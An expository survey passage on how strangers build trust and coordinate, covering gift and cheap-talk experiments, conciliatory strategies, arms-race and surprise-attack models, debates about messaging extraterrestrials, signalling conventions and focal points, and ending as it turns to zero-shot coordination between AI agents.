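Danese and Mittone (2022), in *Pledging one's trustworthiness through gifts*, tested small gifts on 120 students in Italy. The students played 20 rounds of a trust game in which the first mover had ten points to send and the experimenters doubled whatever the first mover sent. In some groups, the second mover could begin by giving the first mover a token: an eraser, a pencil sharpener, a candy, a rubber band or a Monopoly banknote. Some of these groups first voted on the tokens, a step meant to make one of them seem special. The table gives average points per round.

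| Partners | Tokens | Points sent | Points returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing | None | 2.09 | 1.42 |
| Changing | Available | 1.35 | 0.76 |
| Changing | Available after a vote | 2.55 | 1.70 |
| Fixed | None | 5.85 | 7.32 |
| Fixed | Available | 5.98 | 7.66 |
| Fixed | Available after a vote | 5.08 | 6.30 |

Second movers gave a token more than 70% of the time when they had one. Among changing partners, first movers sent about 1.2 points more to those who gave a token than to those who gave nothing. But giving a token did not predict how much the second mover would return. Danese and Mittone classify roughly a third of the cases with changing partners as bait, meaning the second mover used a token to attract points and then betrayed the sender.

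Spence's theory would predict this, because a rubber band costs an honest person and a cheat the same small amount, so both can afford to give one. It is surprising that first movers responded to it at all. Even when 24 new students had to buy their tokens, spending an average of €3.60 each, the amounts sent and returned did not differ significantly from those in the earlier group that had voted.

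With only 20 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Danese and Mittone also point out that real gifts often have ritual meanings that a laboratory cannot create in an hour. Keeping the same partner had a much larger effect than any token, and this effect appeared even without tokens.

### Promises that cost nothing

*Cheap talk* consists of messages that the sender loses nothing by sending and that bind no one. It can still be credible when the speaker has no reason to lie. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) uses two tests for a statement about what the speaker will do. The statement is *self-committing* if a speaker who expects to be believed would then want to carry it out. It is *self-signalling* if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true.

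When two radio operators need to be on the same channel, one who says "I will use channel A" is credible for two reasons. If the other operator believes her, she will want to be on channel A, and if she planned to use channel B, she would not want to send him to A. Neither reason applies to a promise to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, because the player who makes it does better by defecting even if she is believed, and she wants to be believed even if she plans to defect.

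Robert Aumann showed in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990) that the stag hunt can fall between these cases. Farrell and Rabin retell his objection with two hunters, Artemis and Calliope.

| Aumann's stag hunt | Calliope hunts stag | Calliope hunts rabbits |
|---|---|---|
| **Artemis hunts stag** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **Artemis hunts rabbits** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

If Artemis says she will hunt stag and thinks Calliope believes her, she does best to keep her word, so the statement is self-committing. But she would make the same promise if she secretly planned to hunt rabbits, because she will catch more of them if Calliope is chasing a stag. Aumann concluded that Calliope learns nothing from the promise about what Artemis will do. In the stag hunt described at the start, someone who hunts hare gets 3 whatever the other does, so gains nothing by lying.

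Farrell and Rabin accepted the logic of Aumann's objection but suspected that talk would still help. Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997) tested this with 160 people in Manchester in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*. Some played a stag hunt with a safe option that paid the same whatever the partner did, and others played one in which the objection applied. In the sessions with talk, both players announced their plans before choosing.

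| Result | Partner's choice doesn't affect the safe option | Aumann's objection applies |
|---|---|---|
| Both chose the better outcome, no talk | 2% | 5.5% |
| Both chose the better outcome, with talk | 70% | 18.5% |
| Players who promised the risky choice and made it | 87% | 45% |

People made much the same promises in both games but kept them far less often in the second. Even when both players had promised to make the risky choice, they made it less than half the time. The risk in that game is worth taking only if a player is at least 87.5% sure that the partner will take it too, so the players who ignored the promises were right to do so.

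Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, got nearly the opposite result in Barcelona with games like Aumann's. Only one player in each pair sent a written message, and then both chose. When the sender promised to make the risky choice, senders and receivers each made it 94% of the time. Without messages, players made it between 29% and 40% of the time, depending on the payoffs.

The payoffs are unlikely to explain the difference, since one of Charness's games required the same 87.5% confidence as the Manchester game. It may matter that one person spoke instead of two, or that people wrote their promises on paper. People do best by doing what they expect others to do, whether that is keeping such promises or breaking them. Two groups with the same payoffs could therefore settle into different habits, while strangers who have never dealt with each other have no habit to go by.

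Charness also had the sender choose first and write the message afterwards. The message then lost most of its effect, as Farrell had suggested it might. A receiver who knows that the sender has not yet chosen can reason that she will want to keep her word if he believes her, but once she has chosen, she can only be reporting her choice or lying about it.

In the prisoner's dilemma, talk had almost no effect. Senders promised to cooperate 79% of the time, but only 12% of those who promised cooperated. This low rate makes it unlikely that people in Charness's stag hunts kept their promises merely because they had put them in writing.

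All of these players shared a language. Farrell and Rabin note that there is always an equilibrium in which the speaker babbles and the listener treats every message as noise. They call this absurd between people who understand each other, but it is a real possibility for parties that do not yet know what each other's signals mean.

### The secret handshake

A free signal can also help cooperators recognise each other, at least for a while. In *Efficiency in evolutionary games* (1990), the economist Arthur Robson imagined a population stuck in a poor equilibrium and a few mutants that send a new signal, cooperate with anyone who returns it, and treat everyone else as the rest of the population does.

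Suppose everyone defects in the cap game and gets 1. Mutants then appear who make a sign and cooperate only with others who make it. They also get 1 against the old population but 2 against each other, so they do slightly better on average and spread. Making the sign doesn't lower their payoff, and it works only because the defectors don't make it yet.

In a prisoner's dilemma, this success attracts imitators, which give the handshake and then defect. If half the population are handshakers and half are ordinary defectors, a handshaker averages 1.5, while a rare imitator averages 2, getting 3 from every handshaker and 1 from everyone else. As imitators spread, the handshake stops being evidence that a player will cooperate.

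In *Cooperation, Secret Handshakes, and Imitation in the Prisoners' Dilemma*, Wiseman and Yilankaya showed that after the imitators have taken over, a new group with a different handshake can invade them. Cooperation therefore keeps returning, though no single handshake lasts. In the published version, they proved that the population still cooperates for some positive fraction of the time even as mutations become extremely rare.

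Imitation is much less of a threat in a stag hunt. Someone who gives the handshake and then hunts hare while their partner hunts stag gets a payoff of 3, less than the 4 they would get by hunting stag too. The handshake can therefore move a population from hunting hare to hunting stag and remain reliable afterwards.

However, Robson's mutants inherit both the sign and the response to it, and strangers do not. A stranger that happened to make the same sign would be trusted without having done anything to deserve it, and a friendly stranger that did not know the sign would not be trusted.

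### Conciliatory steps by one side

Enemies face a worse form of this difficulty, since each expects the other's promises to be lies. In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way for the United States and the Soviet Union to overcome it, which he called GRIT (graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction).

Under GRIT, one side publicly declares that it wants to reduce tension. It then announces a small, easily verified concession, carries it out on schedule and invites the other side to respond in a way it chooses. If the other side doesn't respond, the first side makes further small concessions for a while, but it keeps the ability to retaliate and does so if attacked. It makes larger concessions only once the other side begins to reciprocate.

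GRIT continues making unanswered friendly moves for longer than tit for tat, which helps when the other side may have missed or misread the first one. It also loses more against a real cheat. In the cap game with a continuation probability of 0.9, a player who makes one unanswered friendly move scores 1 less than a player who always defects, while a player who plans to make three scores about 2.7 less on average.

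Psychologists tested the idea on students, usually with a programmed opponent. Marc Pilisuk and Paul Skolnick (1968) used a game resembling an arms race, in which players could convert missiles into factories. Players cooperated more with opponents that made small conciliatory moves than ordinary pairs did with each other, but only slightly more than with opponents that matched the player's last move. Later experiments by Svenn Lindskold and colleagues were more favourable to GRIT. Students generally cooperated more with programs that announced friendly moves and then carried them out than with programs that copied the player without explanation. The students could read the announcements and knew the payoffs, so the tests show little about parties that cannot understand each other's messages or do not know the payoffs.

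GRIT's weak point is that a cheat can also make small concessions if it expects something bigger in return. The political scientist Andrew Kydd addressed this in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000). In his model, a trustworthy side wants to cooperate as long as the other does, while an untrustworthy side would rather exploit the other's cooperation. A concession is reassuring if it is too large for an untrustworthy side to make but small enough for a trustworthy one to risk.

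The gap between these limits can be narrow, as a simplified example shows. Two sides meet in two exchanges with stakes totaling 10, and choose simultaneously each time. An untrustworthy side has the payoffs of the cap game, and a trustworthy side has the same payoffs except that it gets 1 instead of 3 from exploiting the other. Each side thinks there is a 30% chance that the other is trustworthy. In a single exchange, a trustworthy side would cooperate only if it thought that chance was at least 50%, so here it would not.

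Now suppose trustworthy sides cooperate in the first exchange and untrustworthy ones defect. Suppose also that each side cooperates in the second exchange only if its partner cooperated in the first, except that an untrustworthy side that cooperated in the first defects in the second. The table compares the expected totals from cooperating and defecting in the first exchange.

| First stake | Second stake | Trustworthy: cooperate or defect | Untrustworthy: cooperate or defect |
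|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 12.3 or 10 | 15.0 or 10.6 |
| 4 | 6 | 10.2 or 10 | 12.0 or 12.4 |
| 6 | 4 | 8.8 or 10 | 10.0 or 13.6 |

A first stake of 4 separates trustworthy sides from untrustworthy ones. With a first stake of 1, an untrustworthy side would pretend to be friendly, so cooperation would not be evidence of trustworthiness. With a first stake of 6, even a trustworthy side would not take the risk. In the earlier two-stage game, the first stake had to be more than twice the second to expose a selfish player, because that player was sure that her partner would trust her. Here an untrustworthy side has only a 30% chance of meeting someone it can exploit later, so it has less reason to delay cheating.

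The first stake has to be between about 38% and 43% of the total. If the chance of a trustworthy partner were below 25%, no split would work with these payoffs. Two parties that knew each other's options well might find a suitable concession, but strangers would be unlikely to find one at the first attempt.

Kydd applied his model to the end of the Cold War. A hostile Soviet Union could have made friendly speeches as easily as a peaceful one, so speeches alone could not show which it was. Peaceful assurances in any arms race raise the same doubt. But a government that planned to attack Western Europe would have been reluctant to pull tanks out of Eastern Europe, as Mikhail Gorbachev promised to do in December 1988. This signal depended on decades of study on both sides. By then, Western governments knew what the tanks were for and could check whether they had left.

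### When a concession looks like weakness

A party may also make concessions because it cannot defend itself. Suppose Bill thinks there is a 40% chance that Rose is friendly and strong, a 20% chance that she is friendly and weak, and a 40% chance that she is hostile and strong. He would gain 3 by threatening her if she is weak and lose 1 if she is strong. Threatening her would lose him 0.2 on average, so he leaves her alone.

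Rose then makes a concession that a hostile party would never make. Bill now knows that she is friendly, but the chance that she is weak has risen from 20% to 33%. Threatening her would gain him about 0.3 on average, so her signal gave him a reason to bully her even though it was honest and he read it correctly.

This danger comes only from a greedy Bill, because an honest one would have no wish to threaten Rose even if he decided that she was weak. But the danger increases what she could lose. If she gives up 2 in the hope of gaining 6, she needs at least a 25% chance that he will reciprocate. If a greedy Bill would then extract another 4, she could lose 6 in total, so she needs at least a 50% chance.

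There is experimental evidence that people exploit partners who seem harmless. Gerald Shure, Robert Meeker and Earle Hansford (1965) had people play a bargaining game against a supposed pacifist who refused to use force. Most kept exploiting the pacifist, even after learning the principles behind the refusal. This is a reason to keep the ability to retaliate, but not to avoid all conciliatory first moves, since Osgood insisted that the side making concessions keep its defences.

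Rose can reduce the danger by choosing what to give up. Giving up weapons useful mainly for attack is better than giving up a wall, because the loss would hurt a hostile party more than a friendly one and would not leave her helpless. She can also retaliate if Bill takes advantage of her, although a stranger may not expect this until she does it. If she cannot risk being tested in this way, she can keep her concessions small, but then a hostile party could make them too without risking much.

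## Fear of attack and the decision to stay silent

A trader who loses a sack of salt can try again with someone else. In other first encounters, a party may be destroyed if it reveals itself, or if it waits while the other side prepares to strike. Fear can then prevent cooperation even when both parties want peace.

### Reciprocal fear of surprise attack

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), later a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling imagined going downstairs at night with a gun and meeting an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to.

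Schelling asked whether such fears can really build on each other when both sides reason well. His first example has these payoffs.

| Surprise attack | Other holds back | Other attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Holds back** | 1, 1 | −0.5, 0.5 |
| **Attacks** | 0.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

Suppose each side also has some chance of attacking without good reason, through madness or accident, and both know these chances. If the other side's chance is *P*, holding back earns 1 − 1.5*P* on average and attacking earns 0.5 − 0.5*P*, so holding back is better when *P* is below 50%. If both chances are 20%, neither side has a reason to attack, and each knows this about the other, so worrying about the other's worries doesn't raise either side's chance of attacking above 20%. If one side's chance is 80%, the other attacks in self-defence, and the first side, expecting this, attacks too, making war certain.

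The chance of attack needed to justify striking first falls as the loss from a surprise attack grows. If that loss were 49.5 instead of 0.5, a 1% chance would be enough. This is only because striking first protects the attacker. If a side would suffer the same loss whether or not it struck first, even a strong fear of attack would give it no reason to strike.

Schelling did find a spiral when fear raises the chance of an attack by mistake. A frightened person's finger may slip, and a frightened government may set its warning system to react to weaker evidence, which causes more false alarms. Suppose each side starts with a 2% chance of attacking by mistake and adds half of the other's chance to its own. Both chances then settle at 4%. If each side adds more than the other's full chance, both chances keep rising until war is certain.

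A side can reduce the fear of surprise attack by making its own surprise attacks less effective, or by paying for better warning equipment for the other side. Schelling compared this to two distrustful business partners who keep separate padlocks on a shared vault. If one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him. As a first move between strangers, this makes the other party safer even if it remains suspicious, provided it can tell what it has received.

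### How a few hostile types can start an arms race

In *Arms Races and Negotiations*, Baliga and Sjöström (2004) showed that a spiral can also arise without nervousness or false alarms. In their model, two countries decide simultaneously whether to arm. Neither knows how large the drawbacks of arming are for the other, and these can be political and moral as well as financial.

Suppose each country's cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A country gains 0.05, before subtracting its cost, if it arms alone, and it loses 1 if it is unarmed against an armed rival. If the rival arms with probability *p*, a country does better to arm when its cost is below

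0.05(1 − *p*) + *p*.

If the rival were certain to stay unarmed, this threshold would be 0.05, so only 5% of countries want to arm regardless of what the rival does. But a country that allows for that 5% will arm if its own cost is below 0.0975, so 9.75% will arm, which raises the threshold to about 0.143. Each further round of reasoning adds 5% of the countries that would still have stayed unarmed. After 14 rounds more than half would arm, and the share keeps rising toward 100%. The only equilibrium is for every country to arm, even though in about 90% of pairs neither country would want to arm if it could be sure that the other would not.

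The spiral depends on how costs are distributed. If low costs are rarer, so that the share of countries with a cost below *c* is *c*², only 0.25% want to arm regardless of what others do, and the spiral stops with just under 0.3% arming. Everyone arming is still an equilibrium, but it is no longer the only one.

It can also be enough for both sides to know one side's cost. In the original example, suppose both countries know that Rose's country has a cost above 0.0975. Rose's country can then stay unarmed despite the 5% chance that Bill's country will arm regardless, and Bill's country has no reason to arm out of fear. A party can therefore sometimes stop the spiral and make peace possible by revealing its own cost, without learning the other's.

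### How talk can prevent the arms race

Baliga and Sjöström found an equilibrium in which free messages carry information, even though a promise not to arm seems worthless here for the same reason as in Aumann's stag hunt. Their proof requires the loss from being caught unarmed to exceed the highest cost of arming, so let that loss be 1.5. Without messages, everyone still arms.

| Cost of arming | Message | Action afterwards |
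|---|---|---|
| Below 0.125 (very tough) | "Dove" | Arms |
| 0.125 to 0.375 (fairly tough) | "Hawk" | Arms unless the other also said "hawk" |
| Above 0.375 (normal) | "Dove" | Arms only if the other said "hawk" |

Fairly tough countries mostly want to match what the other country does. They learn exactly what that will be by saying "hawk", since two hawks both stay unarmed and a hawk and a dove both arm. Normal countries say "dove" because saying "hawk" would get them into more arms races. Very tough countries also say "dove", so that they can arm while normal countries stay unarmed. Two doves can trust each other only because the fairly tough countries have said "hawk", which leaves fewer likely aggressors among those that say "dove".

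| Gain from arming alone | Neither arms | Both arm | One arms alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 45.3% | 39.1% | 15.6% |
| 0.001 | 87.7% | 4.7% | 7.6% |

Baliga and Sjöström proved that the chance of peace approaches 100% as the gain from arming alone approaches zero. In these examples, however, talk prevents nearly all arms races only when about one country in a thousand wants to arm whatever the other does. When 5% of countries do, talk prevents fewer than half.

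In any equilibrium where talk prevents some arms races, the most aggressive types will also sometimes deceive a peaceful opponent and then arm against it. Baliga and Sjöström give Hitler, who made a naval agreement with Britain in 1935, as an example of this kind of "false dove".

Talk doesn't help if the advantage of striking first is so large that most parties would attack even a peaceful neighbour. The model also assumes that both sides know how costs are distributed and understand what "hawk" and "dove" mean. Even then, there is another equilibrium in which both sides ignore all messages and arm.

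### Should anyone send messages into space?

Possible extraterrestrial civilisations are the clearest real example of an unknown counterpart, because nobody knows their values, their abilities or whether they exist. The search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) has mostly consisted of listening for signals. In *The SETI Paradox*, Zaitsev proposed the term METI, for messaging to extraterrestrial intelligence, to describe sending them. The paradox is that if every civilisation listens and none transmits, nobody hears anything.

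The main argument against transmitting has a popular form in Liu Cixin's 2008 novel *The Dark Forest*, where civilisations resemble armed hunters hiding among trees. It rests on several premises:

- Other civilisations may be within range, and some may be hostile or frightened enough to attack.
- A civilisation can't learn another's intentions before it has to act.
- Whoever strikes first can destroy the other side safely.
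- Destruction would be far worse than missing a chance of contact.
- A civilisation that sends no messages stays hidden.

From these premises, some people conclude only that civilisations should hide, while others conclude that they should also destroy any civilisation they find. *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (2025) calls hiding the "Dark Forest" strategy and pre-emptive destruction the "Berserker" strategy, although people often call both "Dark Forest". *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) presents staying silent and immediately attacking the source of any signal as a Nash equilibrium, on the assumption that the danger of annihilation outweighs every possible benefit of contact.

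There is no evidence about how many civilisations are hostile. *The game of active search for extra-terrestrial intelligence* (de Vladar, 2012) quotes the physicist Freeman Dyson, who thought it as unscientific to assume that aliens are wise and serene as to assume that they are murderous. Defenders of silence can reply that their argument requires only a small chance of hostility. Baliga and Sjöström's model partly supports them. In it, a few hostile types can frighten the rest into arming, but only if the costs of arming and the losses from being unarmed follow a particular pattern.

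Intentions are hard to learn across interstellar distances. If a party sends a question to a civilisation 30 light years away, it must wait at least 60 years for an answer. It also cannot reveal its location a little at a time, the way a trader can start by sending one sack of salt. *Beijing Daily* (2026) notes that the long delays also leave time for repeated exchanges, which could reduce hostility. But they can protect a party only if it survives the first exchange.

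The assumption that a first strike would be safe is much stronger. *Beijing Daily* objects that interstellar war would be enormously expensive and its gains very uncertain. This matters because *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2019) found that aggression by one side encourages aggression by the other when conflict costs little and moving first brings a large advantage, but discourages it otherwise. A strike might also miss part of its target or reveal the attacker to someone else.

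With *unequal losses*, the break-even chance of a friendly response can be very high. If being destroyed is 1,000 times as bad as contact is good, and any response would be either friendly or destructive, transmitting is worthwhile only if the chance of a friendly response is above 99.9%. The comparison also has to include the dangers of silence, since a silent civilisation might be destroyed because it missed a warning or help from another one. Treating destruction as infinitely bad would therefore rule out both transmitting and silence if each carried any chance of it.

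Finally, hiding may no longer be possible. *Reworking the SETI Paradox* (2020) points out that Earth already displays signs of life and technology, so a civilisation would have to suppress such signs to stay hidden. Haqq-Misra, Busch and colleagues (2012) likewise treat ordinary radio transmissions as detectable across interstellar distances. This weakens the case against sending messages but does not remove it, because a strong signal aimed at one star may reach someone who would not otherwise have noticed Earth.

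Staying silent may also prevent contact. *The Search for Technosignatures* reports Douglas Vakoch's argument that others may be waiting for an explicit attempt at contact before replying. *Mutual detectability* (2020) argues that general silence should be unstable if civilisations are common, because some have more reason than others to transmit first. It finds that, leaving aside possible dangers, civilisations on habitable planets around stars dimmer than the Sun have more reason to signal us than we have to signal them.

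### What the formal models assume

De Vladar modelled the choice between only listening and also broadcasting, against friendly and belligerent civilisations. With friendly ones, broadcasting uses resources, but a two-way exchange can be valuable enough that there are two equilibria, one where both sides stay silent and one where both broadcast. With belligerent ones, a civilisation that broadcasts to a silent listener also loses heavily from being exploited, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma in which both stay silent.

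Since nobody knows which kind of civilisation is listening, de Vladar combined the two games and concluded that humanity should broadcast occasionally. The recommended frequency is roughly inversely proportional to the risk, so it may be extremely low. The model assumes a single game with each civilisation and equal costs and rewards for both sides, though de Vladar acknowledges that most others would probably be older than us. It also assumes that a belligerent civilisation does no such harm if it also broadcasts.

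De Vladar compares sending messages to many civilisations with holding a portfolio of investments. The comparison fails if one bad contact could be fatal, because gains on other shares can make up for an investor's loss, but a destroyed civilisation can't benefit from its other contacts. If each message had an independent one-in-a-million chance of provoking a fatal attack, sending a million of them would give a 63% chance of destruction. Sending messages less often only delays the danger if the programme continues indefinitely.

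The possibility of an unseen third civilisation also weakens the stronger claim, that a civilisation should attack any other it finds. The third civilisation might destroy the threat anyway, help a party that holds back or attack one that strikes. In *First Attack, Final Offensive*, Dam (2026) found that ten of 16 treatments of the decision whether to attack assume a known set of players.

Dam gives an example in which a neighbour is known to attack at every later step, with a 99% chance of destroying its target each time. A pre-emptive strike has a 90% chance of eliminating the neighbour. Even without an attack, the party has only a 90% chance of surviving each step. Counting the present step and two later ones, the party survives for an average of 2.63 steps if it strikes and 1.91 if it does nothing. But striking is certain to remain the better choice only if the chance that an unseen civilisation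 acts is at most 44.5%. With 200 later steps, that limit falls to 3.9%.

Above the limit, whether striking is best depends on what the unseen civilisations would do. Dam proved that the limit is always below 50%, for peaceful choices as well as for strikes, unless the party knows that every alternative would destroy it. This undermines the claim that attacking is the only rational policy, but does not show that peace is safer.

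| Model | Hostility | Advantage of striking first | Hiding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schelling | Known chance of an unjustified attack | Built into the payoffs | Not possible |
| Baliga and Sjöström (2004) | Some types always arm | Small gain from arming alone | Not possible |
| De Vladar | Unknown share of belligerents | Silent listeners can exploit broadcasters | Silence is safe |
| Dam | Neighbour may be hostile or not | Strikes can fail | Others may be unseen |

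None of these models proves that silence keeps a civilisation safe. The first two concern parties that already know of each other, and de Vladar assumes silence is safe. The case for caution about powerful transmissions therefore depends mainly on physical questions, such as how visible Earth already is and whether anyone could attack it, and on how much risk people are willing to accept.

### Rules for replying to a signal

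The International Academy of Astronautics (IAA), a non-governmental organisation, has published principles for handling a detection since 1989. The latest version, the *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, is a position paper dated 1 June 2026. In it, the IAA asks researchers not to reply to a confirmed signal until there have been international consultations, through the United Nations and other broadly representative bodies, on whether to answer and what to say.

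There was some debate about the wording on replies. Garrett, Denning and colleagues (2025), in *SETI Post-Detection Protocols*, report that a 2024 draft was stricter than the 2010 principles, an August 2025 draft was milder, and the September 2025 draft again told researchers to wait. They invited more than 350 people to comment on the August draft and received 30 responses about its text. The IAA's SETI committee approved the final version in a vote held in December 2025 and January 2026. *A new version of the SETI protocols* (Garrett, Denning and colleagues, 2026) describes the approval rate among voters as very high.

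The declaration contains no penalties and leaves the procedures for consultation to a separate agreement. It explicitly excludes messages sent before anyone has detected a signal. Critics of such messages, including the science fiction writer David Brin in *Shouting At the Cosmos*, have asked for a wide public discussion involving historians, biologists and other experts before anyone transmits.

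It is unclear whether replying is riskier than calling out first. Researchers use the San Marino scale to rate the possible hazard of a transmission from the strength of the signal and the kind of message. A reply gets the highest rating for kind of message, and a beacon without a message gets the lowest. In de Vladar's model, by contrast, the danger comes from belligerent civilisations that listen without transmitting, so a civilisation that has already revealed itself would be safer to contact.

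## Being understood without a shared code

A civilisation that decides to answer a signal still has to send something the other side can interpret. A trader who wants to tell a stranger "more salt tomorrow" has the same problem. In the games below, both sides always receive the same payoff, so neither has a reason to deceive the other, and the only difficulty is working out what a signal means.

### Two codes that work equally well

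In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis described *signalling games*, in which a sender knows something that a receiver needs to act on. Suppose a herd is equally likely to be in the north valley or the south valley. Rose can see from a hill which valley it is in, but Bill cannot. She raises a red or a blue flag, and he then walks to one of the valleys. Each gets 1 if Bill finds the herd and 0 if he doesn't.

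| Signalling game | Bill reads red as north, blue as south | Bill reads red as south, blue as north |
|---|---|---|
| **Rose uses red for north, blue for south** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Rose uses red for south, blue for north** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

There are two perfect codes, and the payoffs give no reason to prefer either. Rose and Bill are like the two radio operators choosing a channel, except that each must choose a whole code. If their codes differ, Bill goes to the wrong valley every time, whereas he would find the herd half the time if he ignored the flags.

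The number of possible codes grows quickly. With three messages and three signals there are six, and with ten of each there are more than 3.6 million.

Lewis wanted to explain how words could get their meanings by convention, given that people could not have agreed on their first language by talking. Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, summarise his idea of a convention as a self-sustaining regularity that settles a coordination problem with several possible solutions. Once Rose and Bill both use red for north, neither gains by changing alone. This explains why a code lasts, but not how the two of them arrive at one.

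### How a code can arise through repeated play

In *Signals* (2010), the philosopher Brian Skyrms showed that players can develop a code by trial and error. In one model, Rose has an urn for each valley, holding one red and one blue ball, and chooses her flag by drawing from the urn for the valley where the herd is. Bill has an urn for each flag colour, holding one ball marked "north" and one marked "south", and draws from the urn that matches Rose's flag to choose where to go. They always put back the balls they drew, and whenever Bill finds the herd, each adds another ball of the same kind to the urn they drew from.

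Suppose the herd is in the north, Rose draws red and Bill draws "north". The next time the herd is in the north, their chance of success is 61%. But if the herd is in the south, the chance falls to 42%, because Rose may still raise the red flag and Bill is now more likely to go north when he sees it. On average, their first success raises the chance of another only from 50% to just over 51%.

In *Learning to Signal* (2009), Skyrms and three mathematicians proved that this process nevertheless leads to one of the two perfect codes with probability 1. Luck in the early draws determines which one. The result requires two equally likely states. When the philosopher Jeffrey Barrett simulated the process with three states, roughly one run in ten got stuck with a partly ambiguous code. If the herd is in the north 90% of the time, Bill can do well by always going north, so the players may never develop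 a code.

Players who remember and reason can settle on a code much faster. If Rose raises the red flag and both later learn that the herd was in the north, they can treat this as a precedent and use red for north from then on. One round is enough, even if Bill went the wrong way, but he has to find out where the herd was. A civilisation that must wait 60 years for a reply can't correct misunderstandings this way often.

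### Choosing what stands out

Parties that have only one chance can look for a *focal point*, an option that stands out to both sides, so that each expects the other to choose it. Thomas Schelling introduced the idea in *The Strategy of Conflict*. He asked people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York City without having arranged anything or being able to communicate. Most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. He also asked people to match a partner by naming heads or tails. Of 42 people, 36 said heads, so two of them picked at random would match about 75% of the time.

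In *The Nature of Salience* (1994), Judith Mehta, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden tested whether people give matching answers merely because they have the same favourites. They asked some people to answer freely and paid others for matching an unknown partner. When asked for a flower, about a third of the first group named the rose, compared with two thirds of the second. When asked for a number, the first group most often wrote 7, while the second most often wrote 1. The people trying to match were choosing what they thought others would expect, not simply what they liked.

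Focal points are less reliable when the players want different outcomes. In *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (2008), Vincent Crawford, Uri Gneezy and Yuval Rottenstreich found that labels that helped people make the same choice when payoffs were equal often failed once each player slightly preferred a different option.

A more basic limit for strangers is that an option stands out to both of them only if they share some background. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) makes this point about the New York problem, where somebody who has never heard of Grand Central Station won't think of meeting there.

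Astronomers have therefore looked for focal points in physics, which any civilisation with radio telescopes should know. In 1959, Giuseppe Cocconi and Philip Morrison suggested listening near 1,420 megahertz, the frequency at which hydrogen atoms in space emit radio waves. Others have suggested using a supernova to decide when to look. Suppose one explodes 1,000 light years from Earth and 980 light years from a star that is 50 light years from us. If a civilisation near that star sends a signal as soon as it sees the explosion, the signal reaches Earth 980 + 50 − 1,000 = 30 years after we see the explosion.

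But physics supplies many plausible frequencies, including the hydrogen frequency, twice that frequency or π times it, and the frequencies of various molecules. If sender and listener each pick one of 20 equally plausible frequencies at random, they match only 5% of the time. A listener can avoid this problem by monitoring all 20 at once, as modern receivers can. The listener would still have to work out what the message means, because the choice of frequency only helps with finding it.

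### Options without shared names

Two parties may not have common names for the options they face. Crawford and Haller (1990), in *Learning How to Cooperate*, studied how players with identical preferences can coordinate without such names by using their earlier choices as focal points.

In a simple example, three identical huts stand at equal distances from each other on a round island. Rose and Bill each walk to a hut every evening, hoping to meet, and afterwards each can see where the other went. On the first evening they can only choose at random, so they have a one in three chance of meeting. If they miss each other, exactly one hut is empty. It is the only hut both can describe in the same way, as the one nobody chose, so both can go there on the second evening.

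With two huts, a mismatch leaves no empty hut. Each player can stay or move, and their situations are symmetric, so if both follow the same fixed rule, they both stay or both move, and miss each other again. Each should therefore toss a coin every evening. They then have a 50% chance of meeting each time and need two evenings on average, though they could in principle miss each other forever.

*The Optimal Way to Play the Most Difficult Repeated Coordination Games* (Kuusisto and Rönnholm, 2021) gives the best methods for any number of options.

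| Number of options | Fewest rounds on average | Rounds within which players can guarantee a match |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | No guarantee |
| 3 | 1⅔ | 2 |
| 4 | 2½ | No guarantee |
| 5 | 2⅓ | 3 |
| 6 | 2⅔ | No guarantee |
| 7 | 2⁵⁄₇ | 4 |

With five options, the players do best to avoid every option that either has already tried. Each mismatch rules out two, so after two mismatches only one is left for the third round. With an even number of options, the same method can leave nothing to choose.

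With six or more options, another method is faster on average. After a first mismatch, the players ignore everything except the two options they chose, and each tosses a coin between its own and the other's. They then need two more rounds on average. For *m* options, the chance of a first mismatch is 1 − 1/*m*, so the average total is

1 + 2(1 − 1/*m*) = 3 − 2/*m*.

This is always below three, even with a thousand options. One failed attempt is very useful because it marks two options that both players can recognise.

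Goyal and Janssen (1996), in *Can We Rationally Learn to Coordinate?*, object that reasoning alone is usually not enough for players to coordinate. Suppose Rose and Bill have met in one of two huts and want to meet every evening. They could return to the same hut or alternate between the two, and either plan works if both follow it. But Rose may expect them to return while Bill expects them to alternate. A longer record doesn't fully solve this, because any finite series of choices fits many plans for what comes next. If Rose starts out convinced that Bill will switch sooner or later, she may go on expecting a switch however often he returns to the same hut.

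Even "the same hut" can be ambiguous. If Rose identifies a hut by its position and Bill by the shade it stands in, both could return to what they call the same hut and end up at different huts. Goyal and Janssen use a similar example to show that each player might then accuse the other of having changed.

Kuusisto and Rönnholm agree that players need some convention when several methods are equally good, but argue that rational players should adopt a single best method when there is one. They proved that a single method minimises the average time for every number of options except four. Their games end at the first match, so the players never have to decide whether to repeat or alternate. The two papers therefore disagree less than they seem to. Strangers can often coordinate once by reasoning, but they need a further convention to keep coordinating.

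### AI agents that have never met

Independently developed AI agents face the same problem, which researchers call *zero-shot coordination*. Developers often train cooperative agents by *self-play*, in which an agent practises with a copy of itself. This can produce a code that no other agent understands.

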